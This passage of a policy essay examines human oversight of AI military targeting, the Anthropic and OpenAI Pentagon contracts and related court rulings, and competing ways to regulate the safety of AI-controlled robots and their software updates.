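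How much this omission matters depends on what the approval involves. Suppose a drone and a recommendation program each pick 1,000 targets and are wrong about 100 of them. The drone attacks all 100. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each of the program's recommendations would finish in about five and a half hours. If that check catches one mistake in ten, 90 wrongful attacks still go ahead. Spending ten minutes on each target might catch most of the mistakes, but it would take one officer more than four working weeks.

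In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. According to the magazine, officers often checked only that the target was male, although the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

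The Israeli military replied that it doesn't use AI to identify militants, that such systems are only tools for analysts, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and the military hasn't released records that would show who is right. Even if all six officers' accounts are accurate, they might not have known how other units worked.

The American evidence is more about speed than errors. A US Army targeting officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting system, and 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. The faster pace leaves less time to look for evidence the software missed. It doesn't prove that he was careless, because software can save time by putting maps and images on one screen.

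People also tend to over-trust machines. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a person or an AI. Over-reliance on the AI was most common among people who knew a little about the technology, and it levelled off among those who knew the most. Training may therefore help, though the participants were members of the public, not officers at war.

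The Pentagon's targeting doctrine is moving towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision that the military approved in April 2026 but didn't publish. The revision anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide any.

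A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This may be consistent with the doctrine, which is partly about the future. But the reply doesn't address the harder problem that an officer with only 20 seconds to decide still counts as a human in the loop.

Even rushed human approval has some value. An officer who sees the same mistake several times can stop the process, and investigators know whom to question afterwards. A recommendation program can also help an officer avoid civilians if the officer has time to use its findings. To tell careful review from rubber-stamping, investigators could compare how often officers reject recommendations with how often the software is wrong. If the software is wrong 10% of the time and officers reject only 1% of its recommendations,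 they are approving most of its mistakes.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

With no treaty and a flexible directive, the firmest limits on autonomous weapons in early 2026 were in a private contract. Anthropic, the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, had a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon. The contract allowed many military uses of Claude but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and what it called "lethal autonomous warfare". The ban on autonomous warfare depended on how the military used the model, so it would have applied equally whether Claude ran on a drone or on a distant server. As Anthropic described them, its red lines didn't forbid recommending targets to a person.

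In January, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on the court's opinion, describes what followed. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude's use in the department's systems a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered staff to remove it within 180 days.

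Amodei argued that current models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defence. The Pentagon said it didn't want weapons that operated without human involvement, but that a contractor shouldn't decide which lawful missions the military could carry out. The Pentagon's position has a good democratic argument behind it, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. That argument is weaker where no law covers the use. Because the Directive permits autonomous weapons that pass a review, "any lawful use" includes them.

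Anthropic sued in two courts, under two statutes, and got opposite results. In August, a federal judge in California set aside one supply chain risk designation because the statute behind it requires sabotage or subversion by an adversary. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the second statute covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation, even if Anthropic's motives were good.

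The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government and that the company is considering a further appeal. The ruling is about procurement and doesn't settle when the military may let AI choose targets. But the court's reasoning could affect other AI companies, because most also train their models to refuse some requests.

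### OpenAI's cloud-only argument

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon just after Anthropic refused. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it said that its models wouldn't direct autonomous weapons because the military could use the models only through the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. OpenAI would also run its own safety filters and keep cleared staff involved.

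The contract lets the military use the models for all lawful purposes, but forbids using them to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the policies as they stood when the two sides signed, so a later change shouldn't weaken it. But the policy at that time was the 2023 Directive, which doesn't require a person to approve each target. Preventing the models from directing weapons without such approval therefore depends largely on the cloud restriction.

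Cloud-hosted language models are unsuitable for some weapons. Jamming can cut a drone off from the cloud, and language models respond too slowly to steer one through its final dive. Drones like the later V2U drones, which had no communications link after launch, couldn't use a cloud model either.

But a weapon's functions can be split between several machines. Suppose a surveillance drone sends pictures of a road to a server. A cloud model picks out a truck and sends its position to an attack drone, whose simple on-board software tracks the truck and steers the drone for the last 500 metres. The model might take ten seconds to choose, but a truck travelling at 30 km/h would move only about 83 metres in that time. No person selects the truck, and neither drone carries a large model. Under the Directive and the UN draft, the combination could well be an autonomous weapon.

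Controlling a weapon from a remote server would work best where the enemy can't jam the link, such as against a poorly equipped militia. It would also work for weapons at fixed sites with cable connections. The distance between the server and the weapon wouldn't prevent such use, so only the contract's wording or OpenAI's filters could.

A cloud model can also help make a weapon that later works without it. In Anthropic's drone tests, Claude Fable 5 wrote software that found and followed a particular person. Fan and colleagues used examples from GPT-6 Astra to train a smaller model that could more realistically run on a robot's own computer. Neither project involved weapons, but in both, the large model ran in one place and its work took effect in another. A rule about where a model runs wouldn't cover this kind of help unless it also applied to the code and training data the model produces.

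The cloud's more dependable benefit is that the company can see how customers use its model and cut them off. But Trump's June memorandum directs agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads the memorandum as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. If OpenAI accepted such terms, its staff might still see a model choosing targets on a classified server, but they would have no right to stop it.

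## Should one set of safety rules cover robots and software?

Current rules give a model's developer one set of duties and a robot's manufacturer another, but few of these duties cover how the model behaves once it controls the robot. Lawmakers could close this gap by writing separate rules for embodied AI, by applying one set of rules to every system that can cause a given harm, whatever its form, or by requiring a layered assessment of the model, the robot and the place where it is used. The choice matters most when someone changes the software after the robot is sold.

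### Separate rules for embodied AI

Perlo and colleagues make the fullest case for new rules aimed at robots. They sort the risks into four groups: physical (attacks and accidents), informational (privacy violations and misinformation), economic (including job losses, inequality and concentrated power) and social (including discrimination, unclear liability and emotional attachment to machines).

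They then checked how well existing policies cover 12 risks for classical robots, driverless cars and virtual agents. For five of the risks, including job losses and emotional attachment, they found a serious lack of rules for all three kinds of system. This weakens the case for separate rules in one respect, because a law covering only robots would leave those gaps open for chatbots.

Perlo and colleagues' argument is stronger on physical safety. Cars usually stay on roads, so the conditions they must handle are fairly simple to define, but future robots may move between homes, shops and schools. Consumer-safety laboratories test things like materials and locks, and Perlo and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect them to evaluate a robot's decisions. They also call the EU's record-keeping rules contradictory, because the AI Act's six-month minimum is shorter than the Machinery Regulation's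 one year. That complaint is overstated, since a company that keeps all its records for a year complies with both.

Under one proposal, governments would require safety tests and certification before companies deploy robots. The tests would be harder for a driverless limousine than for a child's toy. Each robot would have a "model card" describing its training, its test results and the settings it was designed for, and the law could confine it to those settings. A black box would record what the sensors detected in the minutes before an accident and, if possible, the robot's reasoning.

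Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company, typically the manufacturer or fleet operator, takes legal responsibility while a car drives itself. German law instead makes the "keeper" of a highly automated car, who is much like an owner, strictly liable for injuries. Perlo and colleagues object that the German rule overlooks the companies that build the car and update its software.

Perlo and colleagues accept that robots and language models share some risks, but argue that many dangers arise from how people use a system, such as a malfunction during surgery. This is a possible reply to sceptics, who could say that making language models safe would make robots safe too. Perlo and colleagues support rules for robots but don't think they are enough by themselves. They also want safeguards for models and developers, and warn lawmakers against starting from scratch.

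China is closest to building a separate regime, at least for humanoids. On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry, MIIT, invited comments on plans for nine mandatory national standards. The standards would cover electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, data protection, recording systems and ethics, according to ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026). The consultation is about whether to start drafting them, according to N1's *Kina uvodi etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026), and the drafters would have 18 months. Chinese companies expect to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, and at that pace they would build another 150,000 before the drafts were due.

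Six other national standards take effect in April 2027. Beijing Daily (2026) reports that they recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people and require a robot to succeed in at least 90% of attempts to pick up rigid objects. The speed limit is a safety rule, but the success rate mostly measures usefulness, and a robot could meet it while dropping one cup of hot tea in ten.

The Chinese plans also show what can go wrong when a category depends on shape. A draft guideline defines humanoids partly by their human-like form, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), so a wheeled robot with the same arms and the same model might not be covered. Much of the planned ethics standard would suit a chatbot equally well. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard barring humanoid robots from fostering emotional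 dependence* (2026) reports that humanoids would have to identify themselves as robots and could not encourage users to depend on them emotionally. The Gemini lawsuit alleges the same kind of dependence on software without a body. The rule that most clearly would not suit a chatbot is that users must confirm any intimate physical contact beforehand.

### One set of rules based on effects

Law professors Casey and Lemley (2020) argue in *You Might Be a Robot* that no one has produced a decent definition of a robot and that there may not be a right one. They advise lawmakers to "regulate verbs, not nouns", meaning that laws should target behaviour rather than types of machine.

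Insurance Journal gives an example from 2016, when the US Congress wanted to stop scalpers from using bots to buy tickets. Congress restricted attempts to get around the protections on ticket websites instead of defining a scalper bot, so the law works however someone builds the bot. Laws based on nouns, such as "driver" or "protected computer", have aged worse. Some states required every car to have a driver, so companies had to put people in the driver's seats of self-driving test cars. A cybersecurity law from the 1980s defines protected computers so broadly that it covers many refrigerators.

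When a law has to distinguish robots from people or from simpler machines, Casey and Lemley would have courts decide case by case, using six criteria based on how the thing functions. They call this "Turing's Razor", after the computer scientist Alan Turing, who proposed judging a machine's intelligence by its behaviour. If a fixed definition is unavoidable, they want regulators to write it, because regulators can replace it faster than legislators can.

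Safety rules based on the harm a system can do might cover any system able to injure people or cut off a town's water, whether it acts through its own motors or someone else's network. Their great advantage is that a company couldn't avoid them by relabeling a product. A humanoid robot would get the same scrutiny whether its manufacturer called it a machine or a household appliance.

But the principle works better for prohibitions than for safety tests. A court can decide afterwards whether someone bypassed a website's protections. "Do not scald anyone" is an equally clear prohibition, but an engineer can't work out from it what to test before the robot goes on sale. If a regulator then writes a test for how safely a machine falls over, it again has to name the types of machine the test covers.

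Relying on courts also has limits. Lemley and Casey (2019) share Calo's concern that a court may find no one at fault. They add that judges are used to ordering people and companies to stop doing something, but such an order may be hard to turn into a change in a robot's behaviour.

Medical device regulation offers a partial model for a single set of rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates surgical robots and software that reads scans under the same law, and sorts both into three classes by risk, so one regulator can evidently handle both robots and software. A manufacturer of AI software can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, including the tests it will run, and updates that follow the plan don't need a new application. However, the FDA's authority depends on a product's intended medical use, and a general-purpose model has no such narrow use.

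### Assessing the model, the machine and the place

In a layered regime, an assessor would test the model once for abilities that matter wherever it runs, such as recognising danger, resisting manipulation and obeying an instruction to stop. Each robot manufacturer would then have its machine and the model assessed together for braking, force and reaction time, and for whether a refusal by the model stops the motors. Finally, rules for each kind of place would limit the robot's speed, its tasks and who could be nearby.

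Aviation has worked roughly like this for decades. Regulators certify a type of engine, then certify the aircraft with that engine installed, and an airline needs its own approval to carry passengers. Drone rules also depend on place. Perlo and colleagues describe EU rules that hold a remote pilot responsible for every flight, even if the drone is autonomous. But national authorities often rely on the pilots' own declarations that they won't endanger people nearby. Limits on where robots may operate could also become just paperwork if nobody inspected the sites.

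China is adding this layer too. etnet (2026) reports on proposed standards for humanoids in two particular settings, electrical substations and appliance factories.

In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) argues for dividing responsibility this way. Liu, who directs embodied AI research at an institute in Shenzhen, observes that model and platform companies control much of what a robot can do, while the consequences occur at the sites that use it. He wants "responsibility to follow control", so that each company has duties in proportion to the decisions it makes. Shared records would connect each model version to the robots and sites that used it. His main concern is jobs rather than injuries, and he acknowledges that the scheme still needs to be piloted. *Safety in Embodied AI*, a 2026 survey, supports a related idea on safety grounds, calling for certification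 of hardware and software stacks and standard incident reports.

Assessing the model, the machine and the place as separate layers can save a lot of testing. If one model runs on eight types of robot in five kinds of place, testing every combination would take 40 assessments, while assessing each layer would take 14: one for the model, eight for the machines and five for the places. This works only if the results for each layer still hold when the layers are combined. A model might read clear images well, a camera might meet its specification and a kitchen might stay within its limits, yet steam on the lens could make the robot fail to detect a hand. A regulator could reduce this risk by testing the most dangerous combinations in full and relying on the layer assessments for the rest.

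### An update to 100,000 robots

Suppose a developer updates a model that controls 60,000 warehouse robots, 30,000 cleaning robots and 10,000 home humanoids, each type from a different manufacturer. The same model also works as an office agent, booking travel and processing invoices. The new version is better at carrying on when information is missing, so it can finish a booking when a web page only partly loads, but it may also keep a robot's arm moving when something partly blocks the camera.

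No country has any of the three regimes in full, so these answers are a judgement about how each would probably work.

| Question | Separate robot rules | One regime based on effects | Layered rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must retest? | The three robot manufacturers | The developer, for every serious harm the model could cause | The developer tests the model, and each manufacturer tests its robot with the model |
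| Who can halt the update? | The robot regulator, but only in robots | One regulator, for every use | The developer, manufacturers and sites, each for what they control, or their regulators |
| Who reports incidents? | The manufacturers | Whoever learns of serious harm | Sites and manufacturers, in a shared system that alerts the developer |
| Who pays for an injury? | A company named in advance | Whoever a court holds responsible | An insurer, which then recovers the money from whoever controlled the faulty part |

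If robots had separate rules, their regulator might never learn that the office agent had begun to guess at missing information, even though that would be a useful early warning. The effects-based regime would collect reports on both robots and office software, but the developer would have to test machines made by other companies. The regulator under that regime might also stop office work because of a fault that was dangerous only in robots, unless it could halt one use at a time.

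Layered rules handle this case best if they require the developer to tell manufacturers what changed and to keep the old version available while they test. Otherwise three companies would have to discover the same fault separately. Manufacturers should test more than whether the robot still completes its tasks. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed benchmark, measures whether a robot stays within its policies, recovers from problems, remains safe as its software changes and lets a person override it.

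Releasing the update gradually would also help. Suppose the fault causes one injury per 100,000 hours of operation and each robot works eight hours a day. Updating all 100,000 robots at once would injure about eight people on the first day, while updating only 1,000 would injure someone about every 12 days. A two-week trial of that size would still have a one in three chance of ending without an injury, so the developer would also need reports of near misses, which are usually more common.

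Halting the update should normally mean returning to the previous version, because stopping every robot where it stands could cause the kind of trouble Wuhan had with its robotaxis. Alt and colleagues add that shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet may require people to visit warehouses, hospitals and homes. If 2% of a fleet of 100,000 robots were offline, 2,000 would keep the faulty version for the time being. Keeping every robot permanently connected would speed up the fix but create security and privacy risks.

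An injured visitor to the warehouse shouldn't have to work out which company caused the fault before getting any money. Under British law on automated cars, the car's insurer already compensates the victim and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible. Lawmakers could add the same arrangement to any of the three regimes.

It would work only if insurers offered cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. If the warehouse's policy had one, its cover might depend on whether a language model had planned the arm's movement. Two visitors with the same injury from the same type of arm could then be treated differently because the arms ran different software. Compulsory insurance would prevent this, though it would make robots more expensive to run.

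### A robot connected to a model its maker never planned for

Suppose a small hotel owns a wheeled robot with an arm, built in 2022 to carry towels along fixed routes. The owner connects it to a general-purpose AI model in the cloud and tells the robot to serve soup. It spills a bowl on a guest.

Certification before sale would have missed this, because the robot only carried towels when the certifier tested it. Perlo and colleagues ask whether the original manufacturer is still at fault when a new model runs on existing hardware, but they don't settle the question. Lawmakers could require the hotel to get a new certificate. However, its owner might not know about the requirement, and testing a single improvised robot could cost more than the robot is worth.

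An effects-based rule would cover the hotel as soon as its robot could injure guests, so no one would need to argue about whether the machine was new, modified or even a robot. But the hotel cannot test a language model, so the rule might have no effect until after the guest was burned.

A layered regime could set a default for any combination of robot and model that nobody has assessed. The robot might be limited to slow movement, little force and staff areas. Before it could serve guests, a company would have to take responsibility for the combination, as Britain requires before authorising a car to drive itself. The model's developer could take on that role, or a specialist firm could inspect the robot and set its limits.

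Enforcing the default would be difficult. The robot's manufacturer might never learn what the hotel had done. The cloud company might notice, because its model would receive camera images and send back positions for an arm. It could require customers who use the model this way to register, but a customer could claim the arm was part of a video game. Speed and force limits built into the robot are harder to avoid, though a machine from 2022 may not have suitable ones.

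The manufacturer usually shouldn't be liable for harm caused by a model it neither supplied nor approved. The case against the manufacturer would be stronger if it had left the robot's controls open to anyone on the hotel's network.

### Duplication, expertise and small machines

Layered rules are the most likely to duplicate duties, because three organisations might have to document the same test or report the same accident. The EU has already had to change its law to spare machinery manufacturers two overlapping assessments. A shared incident form would reduce the duplication, as would letting a manufacturer reuse the developer's test results unless its machine makes them unreliable.

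Investigators would also need to know which model each robot was running. IT Home (2026) reports that a Chinese draft published in November would give every robot a unique identity code. A hardware code wouldn't show which software was controlling the robot at a given time, so the records would also need to include the model version, as Liu proposes.

The identity codes also show how quickly definitions become outdated. China's earlier coding platform, launched in May 2026, covered only humanoids. Six months later, the draft extended the codes to all robots. The change was easy because officials were writing an administrative measure rather than a statute, which supports Casey and Lemley's preference for having regulators write definitions.

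Regulators' lack of AI expertise would be a problem under all three regimes. Perlo and colleagues suggest a national testing laboratory, possibly inside an existing AI safety institute, or private testers. A shared laboratory could serve the regulators of cars, machinery and consumer products, so each regulator wouldn't have to hire its own specialists.

Relying on the companies is dangerous, as aviation shows. American regulators delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software on each plane acted on readings from a single faulty sensor. Regulators do need companies' help, because companies usually know their products best. Humanoid makers UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot, for example, are helping to draft China's ethics standard, according to ABC Color.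 But regulators also need enough experts of their own to tell when a company is wrong.

Strict rules could also burden machines that can barely hurt anyone. Liu would scale compliance costs to the size and risk of a deployment, so that a small experiment wouldn't need as much paperwork as a national rollout. Deployment size is a poor guide by itself, since one heavy robot in a nursery may be more dangerous than 1,000 robot vacuum cleaners.

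Physical limits are a better guide, and EU drone law already uses them. To qualify for one of the lighter classes, a drone must either weigh less than 900 grams or transfer less than 80 joules to a person's head in a crash. Similar limits could exempt most toys and vacuum cleaners without defining a robot. But the limits would have to cover failures as well as normal movement. An 80-kilogram humanoid walking at one metre per second has 40 joules of kinetic energy, but it releases more than 600 if it falls over.
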